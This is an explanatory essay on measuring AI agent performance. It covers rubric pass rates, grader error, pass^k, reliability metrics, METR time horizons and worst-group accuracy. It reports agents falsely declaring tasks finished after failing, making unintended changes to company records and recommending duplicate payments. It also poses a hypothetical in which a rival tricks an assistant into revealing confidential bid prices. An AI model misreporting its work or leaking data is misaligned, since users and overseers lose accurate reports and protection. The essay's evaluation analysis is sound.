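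An all-pass rate can hide differences in safety just as a mean can. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate is less than four points below GPT-6 Astra's, but it failed safety criteria more than twice as often. A user who lets an agent handle payments would probably care more about the difference in safety failures.

The safety failures vary in seriousness. On a task about freight bills, the AI recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40% of runs, which could cost the user money. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the most-failed safety criterion required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the school run failed it. Koc and colleagues found that an answer would fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group just by not mentioning the relevant issue. The 15.7% therefore partly measures incomplete answers rather than harmful actions.

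### Near misses and distant ones

An all-pass rate alone doesn't show how close the failed attempts came to passing. Two benchmarks report both the all-pass rate and the mean score, so readers can estimate how much of the rubric those attempts met.

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and lawyers write 480 tasks based on their own work. The rubrics average about four criteria, and the experts included only requirements that must be met for a task to be complete. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps full of data about an invented user. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant order, the matching bank charge and the emailed receipt, and note any difference in price. Its rubrics average 8.4 criteria.

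The last column below assumes that an attempt that passed met every criterion.

| Benchmark and model | Mean score | All-pass rate | Implied mean score of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX-Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% | 20% |
| *APEX-Agents*, GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 23.0% | 20% |
| *APEX-Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 18.4% | 20% |
| *iOSWorld*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 51.9% | 60% |

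These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the table shows how failures were distributed, not what AI can do now. The *iOSWorld* result also somewhat overstates the model's ability, because Opus 4.6 received a text description of each screen, which an ordinary phone agent wouldn't have. With screenshots alone, it passed only 26.3% of tasks.

The gap between the two scores is wider on *iOSWorld* because its failed attempts came closer to passing. Vidgen and colleagues take their higher mean scores as a sign that agents produce partially useful work even when they fail. Some of the failed attempts were partially useful, but the average one met only a fifth of the criteria the experts considered essential, so a lawyer or banker would often have had to start again.

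Near misses aren't always valuable either. Jang and colleagues found that in 23% of the leading models' failures, the agent had met at least two-thirds of the criteria and then stopped too early. A user can easily finish a half-written note, but if an agent has paid for a taxi to a restaurant where it failed to book a table, the user might have been better off without its help.

### When good parts make a bad package

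Long projects can also fail because parts that look good separately don't fit together. *DeliverBench* tests this by making agents build on their own earlier work. Its eleven projects contain 150 subtasks, and new documents and client feedback arrive along the way. Liu and colleagues grade each subtask when the agent submits it, then grade the complete package that the client receives.

All seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. Claude Opus 5 did best on the final package, with 65.0 out of 100, after averaging 79.8 on the subtasks. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the final rubric adds criteria about the whole package and applies the fatal gates. Still, the individual failures show how a subtask average can mislead.

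In one financial project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent put the new amount in a note about its changes but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. In an audit, the summary included a warning that nobody had verified the sample of records, but the detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete. A grader who looked only at the note or the summary would have found nothing wrong.

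Documents can also be consistent with each other and still be hard to act on. On a forensic accounting project, Opus 5's files scored 100 for agreeing with each other and 88.8 for their individual quality, but only 60 for whether the recipient could act on the package. The agent hadn't made clear which approvals were still outstanding or what had to happen before the report could go out. Rubrics for long projects therefore need criteria for the whole deliverable, which an average of marks for its parts leaves out.

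### Criteria that nobody would insist on

An all-or-nothing rule makes sense only if every criterion is essential, and many rubrics contain criteria that aren't. One *ShellBench* task asks an agent to choose a restaurant that a group of friends can all reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files, and received the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant.

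Without the requirement to name files, the pass rate on this task would have been 91% instead of 29%. The user did ask for the files, and an accountant might reject a report that didn't cite its evidence. But most people planning a dinner with friends would be happy with the right restaurant, even without the file names. Criteria like this also affect how products rank. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information from the whole benchmark, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first.

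Many of the failures would be easy to fix. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of *ShellBench* failures involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the information. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent left out information it had found and should have included.

*FinProBench* gives an even clearer warning about all-or-nothing grading because it includes real work by human practitioners. Wang and colleagues graded the practitioners' financial documents alongside the output of three AI agents on 20 tasks. The human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and the agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. If passing had required meeting every criterion, most of the professionals would have failed too.

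That isn't surprising given how the rubrics were made. Their criteria were based on features that an AI model found in at least 60% of real documents of the same kind. A feature that up to 40% of professionals leave out is probably good practice, but it can't be a condition of acceptance. AI judges also did the grading, and no practitioners checked it, so some of the lost marks may be mistakes.

Evaluators can test whether a rubric suits an all-or-nothing rule by grading work clients have already accepted. If much of it fails, some criteria are optional or the grader is unreliable. METR's study of software patches included this check, using human patches the projects had already merged.

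### Grader errors multiply

Like section minimums in a licensing exam, an all-or-nothing rubric gives good work many chances to fail by mistake. If a grader wrongly fails a share e of the criteria that the work meets, independently, the chance that perfect work passes a rubric with m criteria is

(1 − e)^m.

If a grader has an independent 3% chance of misjudging each criterion, the chance that it passes a perfect deliverable on all ten criteria is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so it rejects 26% of perfect work. With 43 criteria, the typical number in *FinProBench*, it would reject 73%. Under a weighted mean, the same errors would lower a perfect score by about three points on average.

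Because of errors like these, a flawless system would score only 74% on the ten-criterion rubric, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether the other 26% were the system's failures or the grader's. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because mistaken rejections make up a growing share of all rejections.

An error rate of 3% is realistic for some AI judges. In a sample of *ShellBench* decisions, human annotators upheld 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. If the judge passes 90% of criteria overall, these figures imply that it wrongly fails about 2% of the criteria that agents meet. With eight criteria per task, all-or-nothing grading would then reject about 17% of perfect work.

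On the same assumption, the judge would also wrongly pass about 40% of the criteria that agents failed, so the pass rates in *ShellBench* could be too high or too low. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

Short, precise criteria reduce the problem. The judge in *APEX-Agents* wrongly failed 4 of 212 criteria that human experts considered met. At that rate, it would reject about 7% of perfect work if its errors were independent. It made no mistakes on the experts' 480 reference answers. But the experts had checked those answers against the rubrics while writing them, so the judge may do worse on a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

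Automatic checks can be wrong as well. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. These benchmarks have agents operate websites and desktop software, and mostly score them with fixed checks of the answer or the computer's final state. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

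The audit found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the recorded failures, the agent had completed the task but the check rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

This figure is a share of recorded failures, not an error rate per criterion, so it can't go into the formula above. It also leaves out errors in the agents' favour, because Dong and colleagues audited only failures. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which tests agents on office software, but five among 23 on WebArena, which tests them on websites.

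Having a second grader recheck failed work reduces how much good work is rejected but lets more bad work through. If each grader wrongly fails 3% of criteria, independently of the other, and a criterion counts as failed only when both fail it, the share of perfect ten-criterion work that they reject falls from 26% to about 1%. But if each grader misses 16% of real defects, the chance that a single defect gets through rises from 16% to 29%. For a veto criterion, it would usually be better to recheck the passes, as the Remote Labor Index did.

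### Steady progress that looks sudden

An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero and then climb quickly, as the earlier arithmetic for freelance projects showed. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applies similar reasoning to other researchers' reports that some abilities, such as arithmetic with large numbers, were almost absent in smaller language models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. The paper argues that the scoring method often created the jump.

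An answer to a sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets all n digits right with probability p^n. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size.

The same formula applies to a rubric. Suppose a task requires meeting all twenty criteria, and each generation of a model meets 5% more of them than the last.

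| Generation | Criteria met (p) | Tasks with all twenty criteria met (p²⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% |
| 4 | 85% | 4% |
| 5 | 90% | 12% |
| 6 | 95% | 36% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

The middle column is a much better warning than the last column that the models will soon do every task. Someone who looked only at the last column after four generations might conclude that the models weren't improving, three generations before they would do every task.

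Epoch's results fit this pattern. If each of its tasks had twenty independent criteria, Fable's rise from 65% in October to 82% in November would have increased the chance of an acceptable result on a task from 0.02% to about 2%. With eleven tasks, the most likely outcome would still have been no acceptable results. Two rounds without a success are therefore weak evidence that progress is slow.

However, the curve is a poor basis for precise forecasts. Near the top, a small error in p changes the result a lot. For example, p²⁰ is 29% if p is 94% and 44% if p is 96%. Real criteria also aren't independent. On *APEX-Agents*, four independent criteria at Gemini 3 Flash's mean score would give an all-pass rate of about 2%, but the actual rate was 24%. When failures cluster, the all-pass rate starts to rise earlier and climbs more gradually than the curve predicts.

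If a model always meets nineteen of a deliverable's twenty criteria but never meets the twentieth, it cannot improve on the nineteen, and its all-pass rate will stay at zero until it learns to meet the last one. A forecaster should therefore track the pass rate of each essential criterion, especially the lowest, as well as the mean score.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about how to measure ability, and it doesn't make the jump in usefulness an illusion. A client who needs drafts to meet all twenty criteria without human help can use almost nothing from the first few model generations, then a great deal within the next two or three. For a client who can repair the drafts, the benefit may grow almost as steadily as the mean score.

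## Repeated runs and long tasks

An AI system that produces an acceptable bid once may not do so again. Grading a single attempt, however strictly, doesn't show how often the system would succeed on the same task or how its chances of success change as tasks get longer.

### Measuring repeated attempts

Suppose the road-building firm runs its AI system five times on one council notice, and three of the bids are acceptable. From these runs the firm can estimate both pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). For k = 2, it looks at all ten possible pairs of bids. Nine pairs contain at least one acceptable bid, so its estimate of pass@2 is 90%. In three pairs both bids are acceptable, so its estimate of pass^2 is 30%.

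Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formulas. If c of n runs succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over tasks. Both estimates are unbiased, which means that they would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times.

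A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. For the firm's notice, this gives 0.6², or 36%, instead of 30%. Milletarì and Kundu show that the shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For example, when k = 20, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 36% (0.95²⁰), even though the system failed one of those runs.

When answers get graded scores, the corresponding measure is worst-at-k, the lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose five answers to a prompt score 40, 80, 85, 90 and 95. Their mean is 78. The lower score in each of the ten pairs averages 66, which is the worst-at-2 score, and the worst-at-5 score is 40. With the scores sorted from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ, the estimate is

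worst-at-k = [s₁C(n − 1, k − 1) + s₂C(n − 2, k − 1) + … + sₙC(0, k − 1)] / C(n, k).

If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, this is the same as pass^k.

OpenAI used worst-at-k in *HealthBench* (2025), a test of 5,000 conversations about health that a model grades against criteria doctors wrote. The o3 model, which is now old, averaged about 60% on a single answer, but its worst-at-16 score was roughly a third lower. Grading errors cause part of any such drop. If every answer deserved a score of 60 and grading errors had a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of 16 scores would still average about 51.

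### Why the average doesn't determine pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts, in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents as customer-service staff for an online shop and an airline. GPT-4o, one of the best models then, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop's tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was below 25%. This was a poor result for a shop that serves thousands of customers, though far better than the 0.61⁸, or about 2%, expected if all the tasks were equally hard.

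Newer models show the same pattern on a larger test. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. An agent might have to change a booking or update an insurance claim while following a policy that can exceed 3,600 words. Another AI model plays the customer or employee. A program then checks the company's records and passes the attempt only if every required change was made and nothing else changed.

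Each model tried each task 20 times.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20.9% | 31.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 8.9% | 65.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 29.0% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 6.1% | 80.5% | 13.4% |

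GPT-5.4 solved 25.2% of the tasks every time, whereas 0.6536²⁰ is about 0.02%. (Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4 because they use the shortcut. The last column here simply counts the tasks with 20 successes.)

The average leaves such a wide range open because tasks differ in difficulty. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be a model's chances of success on each task, and let p̄ be their average. Then

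p̄^k ≤ pass^k ≤ p̄.

The upper limit holds because succeeding k times is never more likely than succeeding once. A model reaches this limit if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The lower limit applies when all tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, pass^k is higher, because raising each task's chance of success to the kth power and then averaging gives more than averaging first. For instance, two tasks with a 50% chance each have an average pass^2 of 25%, while a task the model always solves and one it never solves also have an average chance of 50% but an average pass^2 of 50%. For k = 2, pass^2 exceeds p̄² by the variance of the chances across tasks.

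For GPT-5.4 with 20 attempts, these limits are 0.02% and 65.4%. The average success rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how many tasks the model can do every time.

Differences between tasks also limit how much retries help, as with the freelance projects. Pass@k lies between p̄ and 1 − (1 − p̄)^k. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra solved 71% of the tasks at least once and Kimi-K3 solved 94%.

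### Choosing tasks to delegate

The choice between Astra and Kimi-K3 is like the road-building firm's choice between Systems B and C. Astra is better for unattended work, but only if the company can find out which tasks belong to the 45.6%.

Finding the tasks an AI does reliably requires running each kind of task repeatedly before handing it over. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of more than 10%, and picking the tasks with perfect records favours those where the AI got lucky. A second batch of runs on the chosen tasks would give a fairer estimate of the failure rate.

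Success rates by type of work are easier to measure and can also guide the choice of model. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level overall, but GPT-5.4 succeeded on 68% of attempts at travel bookings and Opus 5 on 50%. On staff support at a consulting firm, Opus 5 succeeded on 66% and GPT-5.4 on 55%. A company that needed both kinds of work could use a different model for each.

Retries are also harder to use at work than in a benchmark. Li and colleagues reset the company's records before every attempt, but a hotel can't do that after an agent has cancelled the wrong booking. In 43% of the failed attempts they analysed, the records contained an unintended addition or change. The hotel also has to notice the failure, and in 85% of the failed attempts the agent reported that it had finished and asked no further question.

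Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customers. Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations per model and had two AI reviewers look for messages in which the customer invented or contradicted a relevant fact. The reviewers flagged 53 messages sent to GPT-5.4 and nine sent to Opus 5. People who checked a sample of flags from all the models agreed with about half of them. If half of these flags were right, and each faulty message ruined one conversation at random, an otherwise perfect agent that received faulty messages at GPT-5.4's rate would fail at least once in 20 runs on about 40% of tasks. At Opus 5's rate, it would do so on about 9%. The real effect is probably smaller, since many of the messages would do no harm. Still, small faults in a test can greatly reduce pass^20 while barely changing the average.

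Training can make a model more consistent without extending the range of tasks it can do. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, with a reward for each attempt that passed. Its average on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that pass^k also rose but pass@20 hardly moved, so the training mostly helped with tasks the model could already do sometimes. The trained model's success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Chance explains many of these changes, but a company that relied on one of the 126 tasks would want to test it again before upgrading.

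More runs don't make up for having few tasks. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score is

v/M + q/(NM),

where v is the variance of the success chances across tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of 20 tasks and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have calculated 2.5 points and been far too confident.

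### The Princeton reliability study

To engineers, reliability means more than getting the same result every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making to define twelve reliability metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts |
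| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does |

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave the models 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model tried each task five times under normal conditions, and again with reworded instructions, simulated faults and altered data formats.

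Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled the simulated faults well, but many did worse when someone just reworded the instructions.

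The results on predictability matter most for delegation. Newer models' stated confidence is more accurate on average, but it hasn't become consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they will get right from the ones they will get wrong. If a model succeeds on 65% of tasks and reports 65% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its average success rate but doesn't help a manager decide which results to check.

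The comparison between accuracy and consistency needs some care because of how the researchers measured consistency. For a task that a model solves with frequency p, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. Progress on hard tasks can therefore keep the score low for a while. Pass^k never falls when the success rate p rises, so it is a better measure for someone who wants repeated success.

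The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out so that strengths in the other three couldn't offset a catastrophe in 1% of cases.

In late November 2026, Princeton University's *Key Findings* still gave the same conclusions. The team behind Princeton's *HAL*, a broader leaderboard for agents, has paused adding new models. The study doesn't include the latest generation of models, and results on Thinkingbox suggest that some of those are more consistent. GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average was slightly lower than Sol's, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on almost three times as many tasks. One benchmark can't establish a trend, although a difference of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

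### A constant risk of failure

Long tasks raise a similar problem within a single run, because an agent has to work for hours without making a mistake that spoils the result. METR measures this with time horizons, as in its study of code patches. It published its newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

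METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Many jobs need a much higher success rate, so it matters how much shorter a task has to be before the model almost always succeeds. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. To finish a two-hour task, it has to survive the first hour and then the second, so its chance is the square of its chance on a one-hour task. In general, if T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

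S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives the horizon for that rate:

T_p = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p).

For 99% success, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, or 1/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Since 69 is slightly more than 2⁶, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 99% success on a given length of task about 22 months after they reach 50%. If horizons instead double about every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, the delay would be about three and a half years.

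### METR's curve and the missing 99% horizon

METR uses a different curve. In its model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for a success rate of p is then

T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

This puts the 80% horizon at h divided by 4^(1/β), and the 99% horizon at h divided by 99^(1/β).

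The two curves can agree at the success rates that METR publishes and still disagree elsewhere. Under a constant risk, the 80% horizon is 0.322 of the 50% horizon. METR's curve gives the same ratio if β is about 1.22. The 99% horizon is then 1/43 of the 50% horizon, since 99^(1/1.22) is about 43. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Constant risk | METR's curve, matched at 50% and 80% |
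|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but nothing higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace, so METR expects 99% horizons to do the same.

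One of METR's own checks shows how sensitive a 99% horizon would be to a few failures on easy tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.1 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to 2.1 hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the model's record had improved, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit those failures. With these figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 16 seconds for the original data and more than four minutes for the altered data.

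Neither figure sensibly describes what Opus 4.6 could do. METR's formula requires the success rate to approach 100% as tasks get shorter, but real models occasionally fail trivial tasks. If a model fails one task in a hundred however short the tasks are, it has no time horizon for success rates above 99%.

Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR excluded its public tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Long tasks were scarce, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but the November update added much longer tasks.

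The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

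### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

If an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, Ord's model is too pessimistic about very long tasks. An agent might be most likely to fail early in a task, for example, because that is when it misreads the instructions or picks a bad plan.

The horizons of Opus 4.6 look like evidence for this. Under a constant risk, its 80% horizon should have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours, but it was only about an eleventh. The model failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk would predict, given how many of the long ones it completed. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out, can express this. It adds an exponent κ to Ord's formula:

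S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ).

A κ of 1 means constant risk, and a smaller κ means the risk falls with time. The two horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5. METR tested several curves by predicting each model's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of METR's own curve, so we can't tell from these data which shape is right.

The curve could also be this shallow for other reasons. One is the handful of failures on easy tasks. After METR's adjustment for these, κ would be about 0.8, which is much closer to a constant risk. Another is error in the task lengths. METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in only 80% of cases. If some tasks that look short are really long, and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does.

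The third reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It fails 28% of all tasks in the first hour, but in the sixth hour it fails 9% of the tasks still going. The risk seems to have fallen by two-thirds because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though the risk on each task stayed the same.

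Real tasks do differ this much. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, its 99% horizon would have been two minutes. But a user who knew which tasks it always completed could have given it two hours' worth of work at a time. A 99% horizon describes an average over tasks, so it doesn't limit what someone can delegate after testing a particular task.

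Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more direct conflict with a constant risk. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian let the data determine how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, although with a constant risk and a 50% horizon of one hour, the chance of success should drop from 98% to 71% over that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

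This shows that human working time is an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. It doesn't show that agents become less likely to go wrong as they work, because a two-minute task is different from the first two minutes of a 30-minute one. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure, so its results can't show when the fatal mistake happened. To find out, researchers would have to check the records of long attempts and note when each mistake occurred.

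### Error correction

The main objection to compounding is that most mistakes aren't fatal. A programmer who makes an error every ten minutes can still finish a month-long project by finding and fixing the errors along the way, and an agent can do the same.

How much this helps depends on when the agent can make repairs. The table compares three imaginary agents that each make an error on 1% of steps. The first can't correct any errors. The second catches 90% of its errors immediately but never finds the rest. The third can return to earlier work, and at each step when the work contains errors, the agent has a 9% chance of fixing them all.

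| Agent | Success after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Catches 90% of errors immediately | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Can repair errors later | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Catching errors immediately makes the agent's horizons ten times as long, but the remaining errors still compound, and its 99% horizon remains 1/69 of its 50% horizon. Repairing errors later removes the compounding. The agent's success rate then levels off at 90%, however long the task is, because the work always has a 10% chance of containing an unfixed error. But the agent never reaches 99% on any task longer than a single step. To do better, it would need a thorough check at the end or a faster way to find mistakes.

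Evidence on how well real agents recover is mixed. In the Princeton study, most models were nearly as accurate when tools failed at random as when everything worked. On Thinkingbox, however, 80% of an average model's failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. The figure was 97% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for Opus 5. These shares somewhat overstate the role of tool errors, because Li and colleagues counted every failed attempt that contained such an error, even if something else had also gone wrong.

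The errors in the two studies probably differ in kind. An agent can get past a random timeout by trying again, but in one Thinkingbox task, trying again would have produced the same error. An employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. When the agent tried to grant access, the system returned an error because the employee already had access to that program. Under the policy, the agent should have treated the upgrade as a new access request, but it never recovered from the error.

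Agents recover from some errors of this sort. Opus 5 made an average of 1.7 tool errors per attempt and still succeeded two-thirds of the time, so it probably overcame many of them. But the agent can at least see a tool error. In 67% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed the company's records and ended cleanly, and its last tool call had returned no error. The agent then has no obvious reason to look for a mistake. Some mistakes, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer, also can't be undone once the agent finds them.

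## Worst cases and rare failures

A success rate counts a refund sent to the wrong customer the same as a failed attempt that changed nothing. People who worry about serious failures therefore often ask about a system's worst case as well as its average. But the worst case depends on which set of cases is considered.

Suppose the road-building firm puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about roadworks in twenty languages. The assistant may be much less accurate in one language than in the rest. A rival may trick it into revealing the prices the firm plans to bid. Or, about once in 50,000 ordinary conversations, it may tell a lorry driver that a closed bridge is open. The firm could find the weak language by scoring each language separately, and the leak by paying people to attack the assistant. It would need to test the assistant in an enormous number of ordinary conversations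 to find the bridge mistake. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that the assistant is free of the other two problems.

### The worst-served group

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy among a list of groups, such as the assistant's twenty languages. Good answers in English can't raise the score for Polish, but the Polish score is still an average over Polish speakers, so good answers to some of them can hide a terrible answer to another.

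Ranking systems by their worst group can reverse a ranking by average. On Thinkingbox, for example, Claude Opus 5 narrowly beat GPT-5.4 overall, but its lower score on two kinds of work, travel bookings and consulting-firm staff support, was 50%, while GPT-5.4's was 55%. A company that needed one model for both jobs, and cared most about whichever job the model did worse, would choose GPT-5.4. But the difference could easily be luck, because each score has a standard error of up to five points if the benchmark's 507 tasks are split about equally among its five kinds of work.

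Developers can also train a model to do better on its worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. For one, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network could therefore do well on average by using the background and ignoring the bird.

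Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

choose the model that minimises max(L₁, L₂, …, L_m),

where L₁ to L_m are the average losses in the m groups. The bird data has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

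The new objective often made little difference on its own. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero. The errors appeared only on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by also stopping training early, before the networks fitted the training data perfectly.

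| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group training, stopped early: average | Group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

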